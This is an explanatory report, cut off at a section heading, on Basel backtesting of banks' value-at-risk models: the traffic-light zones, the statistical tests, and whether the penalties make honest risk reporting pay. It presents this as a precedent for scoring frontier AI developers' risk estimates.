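# Basel backtesting of banks' own risk models as a precedent for scoring AI developers' risk estimates

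## Why were banks allowed to set capital with their own risk models?

Basel backtesting checks banks' own predictions of loss. Since the late 1990s, large banks have been able to calculate part of their minimum capital with their own risk models. A bank compares its model's predictions with actual results, and if losses exceed the predictions too often, it must hold more capital. The rule comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of bank supervisors whose standards national regulators turn into law.

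The rule addresses a problem that also exists well beyond banking, where the party that knows a risk best often gains by understating it. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, knows its own systems better than any outsider does, but a high estimate of their danger could delay a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this a "structural conflict of interest" and lists among its effects the pressure on safety teams to sign off early to meet a deadline. Banks have been in a similar position since the 1990s, but a bank that uses its own model makes a structured, standardised claim about risk every trading day, which anyone with the data could cleanly verify or falsify. Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make such claims.

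### Capital and the trading book

A bank funds most of its assets with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest is capital, which belongs to the shareholders and takes the first losses (the rules also count some kinds of debt that rank behind depositors). A bank with $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital can lose $8 before its depositors lose anything. Shareholders tend to want less capital, because the same profit on less capital is a higher return, so regulators set a minimum. In 1988 the Basel Committee, created in 1975 by the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries, set it at 8% of a bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

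The 1988 Basel Accord covered credit risk, the chance that a borrower fails to pay, but not market risk, the chance that prices move against the bank. Market risk is concentrated in the trading book, the positions that a bank holds to trade and values daily at market prices. In *Supervision of Market Risk* (1996), Les Austin, then an assistant governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, gave two tests for whether a position belongs there: the bank regularly revalues it at the market price, and the traders can deal on their own authority within set limits.

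Trading grew fast in the late 1980s, and the Basel Accord may have contributed. Weston and Gray (1994) argue in *The Supervisory Treatment of Banks' Market Risk* that rules focused on credit risk gave banks a strong reason to move into business where credit risk looked low and other risks might be higher. Supervisors also wanted banks and securities firms that made the same trades to face similar rules.

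### The fixed formula of 1993

The Basel Committee's first attempt at capital rules for market risk, *Supervisory Treatment of Market Risks* (1993), used the standardised approach, in which the regulator prescribes the formula and weights and each bank supplies its positions. Under the alternative, the internal models approach, the bank calculates its capital requirement with its own model, once the supervisor has approved that model.

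Much of the trouble with the formula came from how it treated offsetting positions. A trader is "long" an asset if they profit when its price rises, and "short" if they profit when it falls. A bank that is long one bond and short a very similar one has cancelled most of its risk, and regulators writing a formula have to decide how much to lower the capital requirement for that.

Under the simple 1993 method for shares, a bank with a diversified book of liquid shares held capital equal to 4% of its gross position (longs plus shorts) plus 8% of its net position (longs minus shorts). In an example from Weston and Gray, a bank is long $330 million and short $195 million. Its charge is $21 million on the gross position of $525 million plus $10.8 million on the net position of $135 million, or $31.8 million in total. The charge on the net position assumes that all share prices move in perfect step,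 so that a short position in a supermarket fully hedges the general market risk of an equal long position in a mining company.

The formula treated bonds in far more detail. It sorted them into thirteen maturity bands, weighted each position by its sensitivity to interest rates, and let longs offset shorts for an additional charge. A bank with weighted longs of $25 million and shorts of $14 million in one band had $14 million of matched positions. It had to hold 10% of that, $1.4 million, because two bonds in the same band do not move exactly together. The charge was higher for matches across bands, up to 150% of the matched amount between the shortest and longest maturities (counting both sides in full would come to 200%). In another of Weston and Gray's examples, the total charge is $49.3 million, of which $22 million reflects the bank's net position and $27.3 million comes from the charges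 on offsets. The formula then added the charges for interest rates, currencies and shares together, as if the worst losses on all three would happen at once.

Weston and Gray, who worked at the Reserve Bank of Australia, ran portfolios through several years of actual Australian prices and measured how well each charge tracked the losses, using the R² statistic, where 1 means perfect tracking. The currency charge, which they tested on positions that banks had reported, scored 0.93. The bond charge scored 0.86 on 300 random portfolios, and a simpler version without the penalties for offsetting across bands scored 0.91. The share charge scored 0.05. It rose to 0.48 when they tilted the random portfolios towards long positions, which suggests that the netting rule was at fault, because risk did not shrink as the net position shrank.

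Critics were therefore right that fixed formulas were crude for shares and that complexity had done little for bonds. Their case was weaker for currencies, although a simulation based on past exchange rates still did better there, at 0.98. The 1993 proposal already let sophisticated banks choose that simulation for currencies, and the later decision on models extended the idea to the rest of the trading book.

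### Value-at-risk and the banks' case

Banks already used their own alternative every day, value-at-risk (VaR). VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability. If a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, it predicts a loss of more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days, which later led regulators to prefer another measure, expected shortfall.

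One common way to compute VaR is historical simulation. The bank applies the price moves from each of, say, the last 500 trading days to its current positions and lists the 500 hypothetical profits and losses. The 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss on the list. This method needs no special rule for offsetting positions, because gains on a long position cancel losses on a short one only to the extent that their prices moved together on those days.

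The Basel Committee's *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* (1995) summarises banks' comments on the 1993 formula. The banks objected that the formula rewarded diversification too little, fitted badly with their own systems and gave them no reason to improve those systems. Many added that their own models were far more accurate, and that calculating the same risk twice would be costly duplication. Nearly all accepted that market risk should carry a capital charge.

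The Committee tested the claim, up to a point. In the second half of 1994 it gave fifteen large banks an identical portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each for the ten-day 99% VaR on the same date. In *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995), the Committee described the results as "quite disparate". Some banks had entered the portfolio differently, and the banks measured options with varying sophistication. After the Committee allowed for these differences, slightly over half the answers were fairly close together, but a significant spread remained, partly because the banks used price histories ranging from a few months to several years. The Committee nonetheless found the study "sufficiently reassuring" to go ahead. That is a generous reading, and the exercise tested only whether the models agreed with one another, not whether they were accurate.

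The Committee used the test to decide what to set by rule. The April 1995 proposal let banks use their own models if they all computed a ten-day 99% VaR from at least a year of price data, ran regular stress tests and kept a risk control unit independent of the traders. Anthony Cluff, executive director of the Bankers Roundtable, an industry group, called the proposal "a great step forward" in American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk*. Charles Freeland of the Bank for International Settlements, which houses the Committee's secretariat, later called the bargain a quid pro quo in which banks could use their models if they accepted higher standards of control. *Capital Requirements for Market Risks Based on Inhouse Models* (Hellwig and Staub, 1996) reports his remarks from a Swiss panel discussion, where he also said that later tests using the Committee's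 parameters had given far closer results.

The Basel Committee published the final version, the market-risk amendment to the Accord, in January 1996, and the Group of Ten countries were to put it into force by the end of 1997. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes the models option as a response to the industry's request. The amendment also let banks count on gains in one market to offset losses in another, which they had not been granted in 1995, provided that the supervisor was satisfied with how they measured the link between markets.

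Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk* that letting banks use their own models would serve the public interest. They expected capital to match each bank's true exposure more closely and, more usefully, to rise and fall with that exposure over time. They also thought a common definition of VaR would let supervisors and investors compare banks, which the figures in annual reports did not allow.

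### What a low number was worth

Required capital was the higher of the previous day's VaR and the average VaR over the past sixty trading days times a multiplier of at least three. In practice, the second figure was nearly always higher. With a multiplier of three, a bank whose average ten-day VaR was $20 million had to hold $60 million. By switching to a model that estimated $15 million for the same positions, it could cut its required capital to $45 million without reducing its risk.

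Daniel Zuberbühler of the Swiss Federal Banking Commission warned the 1996 panel that the reason for having a model would shift from controlling risk to minimising capital. The panel's chairman, Martin Hellwig, an economist at the universities of Basel and Mannheim, expected the same pressure and thought a bank might even keep two sets of models, one for itself and one for the regulator. Robert Gumerlock of Swiss Bank Corporation replied that this would be illegal, since the rules tied the regulatory model to the one used to run the trading desk. Hendricks and Hirtle also relied on this link, because managers who use VaR to run the bank have their own reasons to want it to be accurate.

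That reply has some merit, but it covers only outright double bookkeeping. A bank can run its business on a single model and still choose the assumption that gives the smaller number wherever the evidence leaves room. The Basel Committee had warned of this danger in 1995, when it wrote that the use of models should not introduce a bias towards "less rigorous assumptions". Hellwig conceded that fixed formulas did not avoid the problem either. The 1988 Accord gave mortgages half the risk weight of other loans, and banks responded by shifting towards mortgages, whose real risk was higher than that weight implied.

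The sums at stake were modest at first. Hendricks and Hirtle estimated that the new charge for general market moves would raise required capital at five large American banking companies by roughly 1.5% to 7.5%. The companies' average daily VaR in 1996 lay between $21 million and $45 million, though they defined it differently. Even so, Susan Krause, a senior official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, called the reliance on banks' own models "new territory" in American Banker's *Basel Committee to Grapple With Market Risk at Meeting*, and thought the approach worth considering for other capital rules.

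### Backtesting as the counterweight

The April 1995 proposal outlined a remedy, a "plus" added to a bank's multiplier that would depend on how well its model had predicted and would be zero when the results were satisfactory. The Committee had not yet worked out how to calculate it. Banks welcomed the principle and asked for details, which the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) provided alongside the amendment. Many banks already compared their daily VaR with the next day's profit or loss, and the Committee adopted the simplest form of that comparison. It counts exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeds the reported VaR, and too many in a year raise the bank's multiplier.

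The Basel Committee acknowledged that no setting of the backtest could catch all the bad models without also raising false alarms about many good ones, and that the industry had not settled on a single method. It went ahead because it thought a clear framework, "though limited and imperfect", was better than leaving everything to the supervisor's judgement or having a standard with no incentives.

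The US Federal Reserve had also put a more radical idea, "pre-commitment", out for discussion. A bank would choose how much capital to set aside for trading losses and face a penalty if it lost more, so nobody would need to judge its model. Werner Hermann of the Swiss National Bank objected that a fine would further weaken a bank that had just taken a loss, and that a ban on further risk-taking could push many banks into selling at the same moment. Backtesting avoids only part of this problem, since a higher multiplier also tends to come after a run of losses.

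Hellwig, the sharpest critic of the test itself, told the panel that its criteria were "not unproblematic", and that the Committee had therefore left the consequences of failing them "vague" and largely up to the regulators. There were two complaints about the criteria. The test treats a year as 250 independent draws from an unchanging process, but markets change, so a good score last year may mean little for next year. Counting exceptions also leaves out the size of the losses, which matters most to a bank's survival.

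The charge of vagueness was mostly fair. A supervisor could waive the capital increase for a middling result if the bank showed that its model was sound, and the Committee wanted the increase to be automatic only for the worst results. Hellwig doubted that regulators would use this discretion well, because they could not match the salaries of the people who built the models and had little more reason to be tough than an accountant afraid of losing a client. Hermann was less worried about the talent gap, remarking that nobody minds if a football referee plays worse than the players. Hellwig still saw no reasonable alternative to using the banks' models. The chair suggested moving the people who build them further from the bank's management, perhaps by making risk assessment an independent profession, as auditing is.

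## How does the traffic-light test work, and how much can it detect?

The test takes little more than subtraction and counting. At the close of each trading day, the bank runs its model on its current positions and records the one-day 99% VaR. A day later, it counts the day as an exception if the trading book has lost more than that. Each quarter, the bank adds up its exceptions over the most recent twelve months, about 250 trading days. The total places it in a green, yellow or red zone, which is why the test is nicknamed the traffic light.

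A supervisor can't easily judge a model by its total exceptions for the year, because an accurate model will sometimes produce five through bad luck and a poor one will sometimes produce two through good luck.

### From the count to the capital charge

Required capital depends on a ten-day VaR, but the backtest uses a one-day VaR. The Basel Committee chose the shorter period because a large trading bank changes its portfolio so much over ten days that the outcome would be a poor test of a forecast made for the starting portfolio. Ten-day periods would also give a much smaller sample. A year contains only 25 that don't overlap, so an accurate 99% model would produce an exception about once every four years.

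The multiplier starts at three and rises with the count. The 1996 values, which also appear in the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* of 2019, are:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 8.11% |
| Green | 1 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 28.58% |
| Green | 2 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 54.32% |
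| Green | 3 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 75.81% |
| Green | 4 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 89.22% |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 | 3.40 | 95.88% |
| Yellow | 6 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 98.63% |
| Yellow | 7 | 0.65 | 3.65 | 99.60% |
| Yellow | 8 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 99.89% |
| Yellow | 9 | 0.85 | 3.85 | 99.97% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | 4.00 | 99.99% (for ten) |

A bank whose ten-day VaR has averaged $100 million over the past 60 trading days must hold $300 million if it has three exceptions, which puts it in the green zone. Seven exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.65 and the requirement to $365 million. Twelve put the bank in the red zone, where the requirement is $400 million for any count of ten or more. Each count covers the previous twelve months, so one bad week can affect four quarterly counts in a row.

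Required capital reacts slowly to a jump in risk because the multiplier applies only to the 60-day average VaR, not to yesterday's VaR. *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), the US version of the rule in the Federal Register, makes this explicit. If the bank in the green zone doubles its positions overnight and its VaR jumps from $100 million to $200 million, the 60-day average rises only to $101.7 million, and the requirement rises from $300 million to $305 million. Yesterday's VaR sets the requirement only if it exceeds three times the average. A jump to $350 million would be enough, because three times the new average is $312.5 million.

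Some later accounts get these details wrong. *Backtesting for Risk-Based Regulatory Capital* (Kerkhof and Melenberg, 2002) multiplies whichever VaR figure is larger, which would give the bank with doubled positions a capital requirement of $600 million. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) replaces the yellow-zone multipliers with a straight line that gives 3.60 for seven exceptions.

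The VaR that the bank backtests also differs somewhat from the VaR that sets its capital. The rules let banks scale a one-day figure up to ten days, commonly by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The example bank therefore has a one-day VaR of about $32 million, and an exception is a day on which it loses more than that. The scaling is valid only under certain statistical assumptions, which a one-day backtest cannot check. US regulators also had banks test the one-day VaR that they calculated for their own risk management, which could differ from the regulatory version in other ways. This kept the test on the model that managers actually used, as most of the banks had asked, but it meant that the test did not directly check the number that determined capital.

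Even a bank with a clean record holds capital of three times its average VaR. The Basel Committee explained that capital has to cover losses that build up over a long bad spell, and that models have known weaknesses. Extreme price moves happen more often than the normal distribution implies, past volatility can be a poor guide to the future, and models that use end-of-day positions miss trading during the day. Many American commenters thought three was far too high and suggested a minimum of one. A few asked regulators to let the multiplier fall below three for models that performed exceptionally well. US regulators kept three as the minimum, so a bank with zero exceptions gets the same multiplier as a bank with four.

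### Which profit counts as the outcome

A forecast made at Monday's close covers the positions the bank holds at that moment. During Tuesday its traders buy and sell, and the bank earns fees and commissions, so Tuesday's result reflects more than the forecast covered. The Basel Committee therefore distinguished the actual outcome, which is the profit or loss the bank made, from the hypothetical outcome. The latter is what the bank would have made if Monday's closing positions had stayed unchanged through Tuesday.

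The hypothetical and actual losses can give different results. Suppose the VaR is $10 million, Monday's positions lose $11 million and the bank earns $3 million in fees. The hypothetical loss is an exception, but the actual loss of $8 million is not. Fees come in steadily, so they can hide a faulty model for a long time. Trading during the day can instead cause an exception when the model is sound, if the bank loses heavily on positions it opened after the forecast.

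The hypothetical comparison is clearly the better test of whether a bank calculates VaR correctly, as the Committee said. It still saw value in the comparison with actual results, because repeated exceptions there can reveal trading risk that a correctly calculated VaR leaves out. It urged banks to develop both tests and left national supervisors to decide which to emphasise. To correct for fees, some had suggested the cruder method of subtracting the average daily result from each day's result before counting exceptions.

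US regulators chose to use actual outcomes, including fees. Almost everyone who commented on the question supported this, arguing that actual results capture how managers respond to changing conditions and that a system for calculating hypothetical results would be expensive. The expense was probably real, but using actual results also benefited the banks by letting fees offset trading losses in the official count.

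### Where the zones come from

Suppose a model is exactly right, so that every day carries a 1% chance of an exception regardless of what happened on other days. The number of exceptions in 250 days then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly x exceptions is

P(x) = [250! / (x! × (250 − x)!)] × 0.01ˣ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ˣ

The chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, and the chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. Adding up the chances for successive counts gives the running totals in the last column of the table above. The Committee started the yellow zone at five exceptions, the first count where the running total reaches 95%, and the red zone at ten, where it reaches 99.99%. A supervisor can find the boundaries for a different number of days in the same way.

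An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of landing in the yellow zone or worse in a given year. This is higher than the 5% that the 95% figure seems to imply, because the yellow zone includes models with exactly five exceptions. Over ten separate years, an accurate model has about a two-in-three chance of landing outside the green zone at least once. It would land in the red zone, with ten or more exceptions, in about one year in 4,000.

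Inaccurate models go undetected far more often. The next table shows how three cut-offs would perform if the supervisor rejected every model that reached them. Coverage is the true share of days on which the loss stays within the reported VaR.

| Reject the model at | Accurate model (99% coverage) wrongly rejected | 98% coverage wrongly accepted | 97% coverage wrongly accepted | 96% coverage wrongly accepted | 95% coverage wrongly accepted |
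|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more (yellow zone) | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more (red zone) | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

A cut-off of five catches most models with 97% coverage or worse, but it also wrongly flags about one accurate model in nine and misses a model with 98% coverage in 43.9% of years. A cut-off of ten almost never flags an accurate model, but it misses most inaccurate ones. A model with 95% coverage has five times as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays out of the red zone in about one year in five. The Committee therefore set two thresholds and told supervisors to seek more information about results that fall between them.

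Small differences in coverage correspond to substantial differences in VaR. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, the 98% VaR is 2.05 and the 97% VaR is 1.88. A bank that reports its 98% VaR as its 99% VaR therefore understates its risk by about 12%, and one that reports its 97% VaR understates it by almost a fifth. Campbell, a Federal Reserve economist, calculated that the 97% VaR would be 27% too low under a fatter-tailed distribution (a t distribution with five degrees of freedom). Whether a bank benefits from understating its risk also depends on the size of the penalty.

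The Committee set each increase in the multiplier to correct for the understatement of risk that the number of exceptions implies. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is about 1.14 times the 98% VaR, and 3 × 1.14 is roughly 3.4, so the Committee added 0.40. It wrote that concern about fat tails also influenced the values, but that influence is hard to see, because the same normal calculation reproduces every other addition in the table to within about 0.03. Under Campbell's fatter-tailed distribution, a bank with 97% coverage would need a multiplier of about 4.1 to meet the 99% standard. Such a bank would typically have seven or eight exceptions, which raise its multiplier only to 3.65 or 3.75.

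These figures are correct only if exceptions are independent and the good model's exception rate is exactly 1%. Kerkhof and Melenberg object to both assumptions. Exceptions in real data tend to cluster, and even a bank that does everything right estimates VaR with some error because its price history is limited. Both problems make the number of exceptions vary more than in the binomial table, so the true false-alarm rate is probably higher than 10.8%.

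### What the supervisor decides

In the yellow zone, the burden of proof is on the bank. It should document and explain every exception, and it can also submit backtests of individual trading units, which may trace the problem to one desk, or tests at confidence levels other than 99%. The Committee sorted the possible explanations into four classes and gave guidance on each.

| Explanation | Example | Expected response |
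|---|---|---|
| The model lacks basic integrity | An overseas office reports its positions wrongly, or the computer divides by 250 when it should divide by 225 | Raise the multiplier, and consider withdrawing approval if the problem is severe |
| The model could be more precise | It groups bonds into too few maturity bands | Raise the multiplier if this bank's model has the problem more than others do |
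| Bad luck, or markets moved unexpectedly | Prices moved further than the model predicted, or stopped moving together | Accept that this will happen at times; a bout of high volatility need not mean that the model needs a redesign |
| Trading during the day | The bank made a large, loss-making change to its positions after the forecast | Consider raising the multiplier |

The classes are sensible, but the bank supplies most of the evidence for choosing between them. It has an interest in attributing exceptions to bad luck, and after a turbulent month that explanation will often be partly true. The supervisor then has to judge whether the turbulence was unforeseeable or the model was slow to react.

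In the red zone, along with the automatic increase, the supervisor should investigate the cause and require the bank to start improving its model at once. The supervisor can be more lenient only after a sudden, major shift in markets. If volatility jumps and the bank cannot update its estimates overnight, it may have ten exceptions in a short time for a single reason, which is weaker evidence against the model than ten unrelated exceptions. The supervisor might then only require the bank to build the new conditions into its model as fast as it can. The Committee wanted this leniency "only under the most extraordinary circumstances".

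The US rule gives supervisors more discretion. The number of exceptions creates only a presumption about the multiplier, even at ten or more, and supervisors may exclude exceptions caused by a market shift, such as abnormal changes in interest or exchange rates, major political events or natural disasters. They may also consider how the bank responded to an exception, because the regulators did not want to penalise a bank that had already fixed its model. Two commenters had wanted to excuse any event that affected a whole market or asset class and hit many institutions. The regulators did not write that into the rule, but their own examples come close to it. A supervisor who excluded such exceptions freely would remove the days on which many banks' models failed together.

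### Testing the rate and the timing of exceptions

Economists soon proposed more formal ways of reading the same record. The best-known test of the exception rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how likely the record would be if the true rate were the promised one, p = 1%, with how likely it would be if the true rate were the one observed, p̂ = x/T, where x is the number of exceptions in T days. The test statistic is

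LR = 2 × [x ln(p̂/p) + (T − x) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))]

If exceptions occur on exactly 1% of days, both logarithms are zero and so is the statistic. The statistic grows as the observed rate moves away from 1% in either direction. By convention, a model is rejected if the statistic is above 3.84, which happens to an accurate model about 5% of the time in large samples. Over 250 days, five exceptions give 1.96, seven give 5.50 and ten give about 13. The conventional test therefore rejects a model at seven exceptions, while the yellow zone starts at five.

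Kupiec's test also measures the strength of the evidence, and it works for any target rate and any length of record. It can flag a model with too few exceptions, which the Basel zones ignore. But it is still limited by the small sample. Campbell reports from Kupiec's work that one year of data gives a 65% chance of catching a bank that reports its 97% VaR as its 99% VaR. (Campbell puts the cut-off at eight exceptions, but the 65% fits a cut-off of seven.) Two years of data raise the chance to roughly 90%, but the supervisor then has to wait twice as long for a completely new set of data.

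Campbell also simulated 1,000 one-year records for banks that always reported VaR a fixed percentage below its true value. When banks under-reported by 5%, Kupiec's test detected it in 6.3% of the records, barely more often than it would reject a bank that reported accurately. The detection rate rose to 19.4% for under-reporting of 10%, 43.8% for 15%, 69.0% for 20% and 79.7% for 25%. One year of exceptions can therefore reveal a large understatement but is nearly useless for detecting a small one.

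Neither Kupiec's test nor the Basel count depends on when the exceptions happened. Campbell suggests that four exceptions in a row may be a stronger sign of poor risk management than eight spread evenly, because the bank kept reporting a VaR that was too low while its risk stayed high. Under the Basel rule, four exceptions leave the multiplier at 3, and eight raise it to 3.75.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, set out a framework for judging forecasts against conditions at the time, and the clustering test that came out of it checks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. The tester sorts each pair of consecutive days into one of four groups. Let n₀₀ be the number of pairs with no exception on either day, n₀₁ the number with an exception on the second day only, n₁₀ on the first day only, and n₁₁ on both. Three rates follow:

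π₀₁ = n₀₁ / (n₀₀ + n₀₁), the exception rate after a normal day

π₁₁ = n₁₁ / (n₁₀ + n₁₁), the exception rate after an exception

π = (n₀₁ + n₁₁) / (n₀₀ + n₀₁ + n₁₀ + n₁₁), the rate over all pairs

If exceptions are independent, the rate after an exception should match the rate after a normal day. The test compares a record with two separate rates to one with a single rate:

LR(ind) = 2 × [n₀₀ ln(1 − π₀₁) + n₀₁ ln π₀₁ + n₁₀ ln(1 − π₁₁) + n₁₁ ln π₁₁ − (n₀₀ + n₁₀) ln(1 − π) − (n₀₁ + n₁₁) ln π]

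The conventional cut-off is again 3.84. Four consecutive exceptions in the middle of a 250-day record give n₁₁ = 3, n₁₀ = 1, n₀₁ = 1 and n₀₀ = 244, and a statistic of about 23.5. Four exceptions on scattered days give a statistic of about 0.1. Kupiec's statistic is 0.77 in both cases, so only the clustering test distinguishes them. Adding the two statistics gives a joint test of rate and timing, with a cut-off of 5.99.

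The clustering test checks only whether the chance of an exception depends on the day before, so it would have no power to detect exceptions that tended to return after a week. A later version by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the time between exceptions instead. In one setting that Campbell describes, it detected a faulty model 46% of the time, against 28% for the clustering test. The joint test is slightly weaker than the clustering test when timing is the only fault. Campbell gives the example of a 5% VaR where exceptions occur at the right overall rate, but the chance of one is 20% the day after another and 4.2% otherwise. With a year of data, the joint test detected the problem 50% of the time and the clustering test 56%.

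In simulations at the 99% level, Lopez's *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (1998) found that the joint test was only a little better than Kupiec's test at detecting wrong models. Lopez, a Federal Reserve economist, generated returns with changing volatility and compared the correct model with seven alternatives. Kupiec's test rejected one alternative, historical simulation using the last 500 days, in 23.2% of the simulated records, and the joint test rejected it in 33.1%. A model that assumed constant volatility and set it too low was rejected more often, in 52.3% of records by Kupiec's test and 56.3% by the joint test. Both tests had trouble rejecting models that tracked volatility with a moving average, but this is less worrying because those models gave nearly the right VaR. The alternative rejected most often, at 81.7% and 91.6%, appears to have failed because its VaR was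 too high, an error the Basel zones would never have penalised.

The clustering test also treats some records more harshly than the Basel Committee did. The Committee saw ten exceptions from one market shift as a possible reason for leniency, but a cluster like that makes the clustering statistic very large, because the model did not catch up with the market. A supervisor could reconcile the two views by excusing the first few misses and asking how long the bank took to adjust, but the 1996 count ignores adjustment time.

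### What a yes-or-no record leaves out

The count ignores the size of losses, so when the VaR is $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $100 million each add one exception. The Committee recognised that losses far above the VaR are more worrying than losses just above it, and both it and the US regulators allowed supervisors to consider the size of the excess. Neither included the size in the formula, although some commenters on the US proposal had asked for this.

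The results of ordinary days go unused too. A bank could report where each day's profit or loss fell in the full range of outcomes that its model had predicted, as Kerkhof and Melenberg proposed. The supervisor could then check that the worst 5% of predicted outcomes happened 5% of the time, and so on. Campbell tried a simple version that sorts days into four groups, namely the worst 1% of predicted outcomes, the next 4%, the next 5% and the remaining 90%. In 250 days, an accurate model should put 2.5, 10, 12.5 and 225 days in them. Pearson's Q statistic measures the departure from those numbers:

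Q = the sum over the four groups of (observed days − expected days)² / expected days

In Campbell's simulations, this test detected under-reporting of 10% in 35.9% of records, against 19.4% for Kupiec's test. At 25% under-reporting, the rates were 94.2% and 79.7%. But the test requires the bank to disclose much more of its forecast, and a bank whose VaR is right may still fail because its model describes moderate losses badly.

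Lopez put the size of the losses into a score. A day without an exception scores zero, and a day with one scores one plus the square of the amount by which the loss exceeded the VaR. With amounts in millions of dollars and a VaR of $10 million, a loss of $11 million scores 2 and a loss of $20 million scores 101. In the simulations, this score ranked the correct model ahead of historical simulation 51.5% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a score based on the number of exceptions alone.

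A regulator also needs to know what score is too high. Lopez suggested assuming a distribution for the bank's returns, simulating many one-year scores from it, and looking more closely at any bank whose score was unusually high compared with the simulated ones, for example in the top 20%. Campbell points out that a high score could then mean either that the bank's model is wrong or that the regulator's assumption is. Counting exceptions requires no assumption about how profits and losses are distributed, and the Committee said it chose this method mainly because it is simple and relies on few assumptions.

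## Does the penalty make honest reporting pay?

A bank that reports a low VaR benefits almost at once because it can hold less capital. The penalty comes later, and only if losses exceed the reported figure often enough to raise the multiplier. Honest reporting is in the bank's financial interest only if the expected penalty is larger than the benefit, and a short calculation can compare the two under the 1996 schedule.

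### The price of a low number

A bank whose true ten-day VaR is always $100 million must hold $300 million of capital if it reports honestly and its multiplier is three. Reporting $80 million cuts the requirement to $240 million, but it also produces more exceptions, because the backtest then compares each day's loss with a figure that is a fifth too small. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the bank's reported daily figure is 1.86 standard deviations instead of 2.33, and losses exceed it on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement back to $300 million, so the bank saves nothing.

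The number of exceptions varies by chance, so the bank has to weigh each possible multiplier by its probability. The table does this using the binomial formula and the 1996 add-ons. The calculation is original to this report and assumes that the bank has under-reported by the same proportion every day for at least a year. The last two columns repeat the calculation for Campbell's fatter-tailed distribution.

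| Share of true VaR reported | Expected exceptions a year | Average multiplier | Capital as a multiple of true VaR | Expected exceptions, fat tails | Capital as a multiple of true VaR, fat tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.5 | 3.05 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3.26 | 2.94 | 3.6 | 2.84 |
| 80% | 7.8 | 3.67 | 2.93 | 5.4 | 2.70 |
| 70% | 12.9 | 3.95 | 2.77 | 8.1 | 2.59 |
| 50% | 30.6 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 19.2 | 2.00 |

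An honest bank holds capital of 3.05 times its true VaR on average, rather than 3 times, because bad luck sometimes puts it in the yellow zone. Under normal returns, a bank that reports 80% or 90% of its VaR holds about 4% less capital than an honest one. The schedule does fairly well in this range, but under-reporting never requires more capital than honesty. Each add-on is sized only to correct the understatement, so on average it restores most of the missing capital and adds no further penalty.

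Larger understatements save a bank much more capital. The multiplier stops at 4, so after ten exceptions, further ones don't raise the bank's capital requirement. The add-on also applies to the figure the bank reported. A bank that reports $50 million instead of $100 million saves $150 million of capital at a multiplier of 3, and the largest add-on restores only $50 million of that. It ends up holding about a third less capital than an honest bank, even though it is almost always in the red zone. The multiplier would have to reach 6.1 to remove the gain.

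### Fat tails and slow counts

Fat tails make under-reporting more attractive, because lowering the reported VaR adds fewer exceptions when extreme losses are more spread out. A bank that reports 80% of its VaR expects five exceptions, instead of the eight it would expect with thinner tails, and saves 11% of its capital. A bank that reports 70% saves 15% and typically has eight exceptions, which leaves it in the yellow zone, where it can still argue that it was unlucky.

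Exceptions tend to cluster, an objection Kerkhof and Melenberg raised against the Basel test, and this probably also weakens the incentive to report honestly. An honest bank will more often fall into the yellow zone after one bad month, while a bank that under-reports its risk through a calm year may have very few exceptions.

Delay also helps a bank that under-reports. Suppose the bank with the $100 million VaR has been reporting honestly and starts reporting $80 million. After 60 trading days, its average reported VaR is $80 million and its requirement has fallen to $240 million. At the first quarterly count, three-quarters of the record still dates from its honest period, so it expects only 3.8 exceptions and has about a two-in-three chance of staying in the green zone. If it reported $50 million instead, its requirement would fall to $150 million, but it would expect nine or ten exceptions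 by the first count, so the benefit would not last as long.

The delay also discourages a bank from returning to honest reporting. If the bank that reported half its true VaR starts reporting honestly, its old exceptions stay on the record for up to a year. During that time it holds $400 million in capital, against $200 million if it keeps under-reporting. In the red zone, each dollar of reported VaR requires four dollars of capital instead of three, so a bank that has been caught has a stronger reason to under-report than it had at the start.

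Early published work reached a similar conclusion. In *Testing backtesting*, Lucas (1998) modelled a bank choosing its internal model under a simplified version of the Basel rules. The bank disliked required capital because it could use the money elsewhere, and it generally had a strong incentive to pick a model that understated its VaR. Lucas checked this result with different planning horizons and fatter tails. The journal version, *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models* (Lucas, 2001), also varied the bank's attitude to risk and how heavily it discounted the future. It concluded that only a much stricter penalty scheme would align the bank's incentives with the supervisor's.

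### When capital is scarce now

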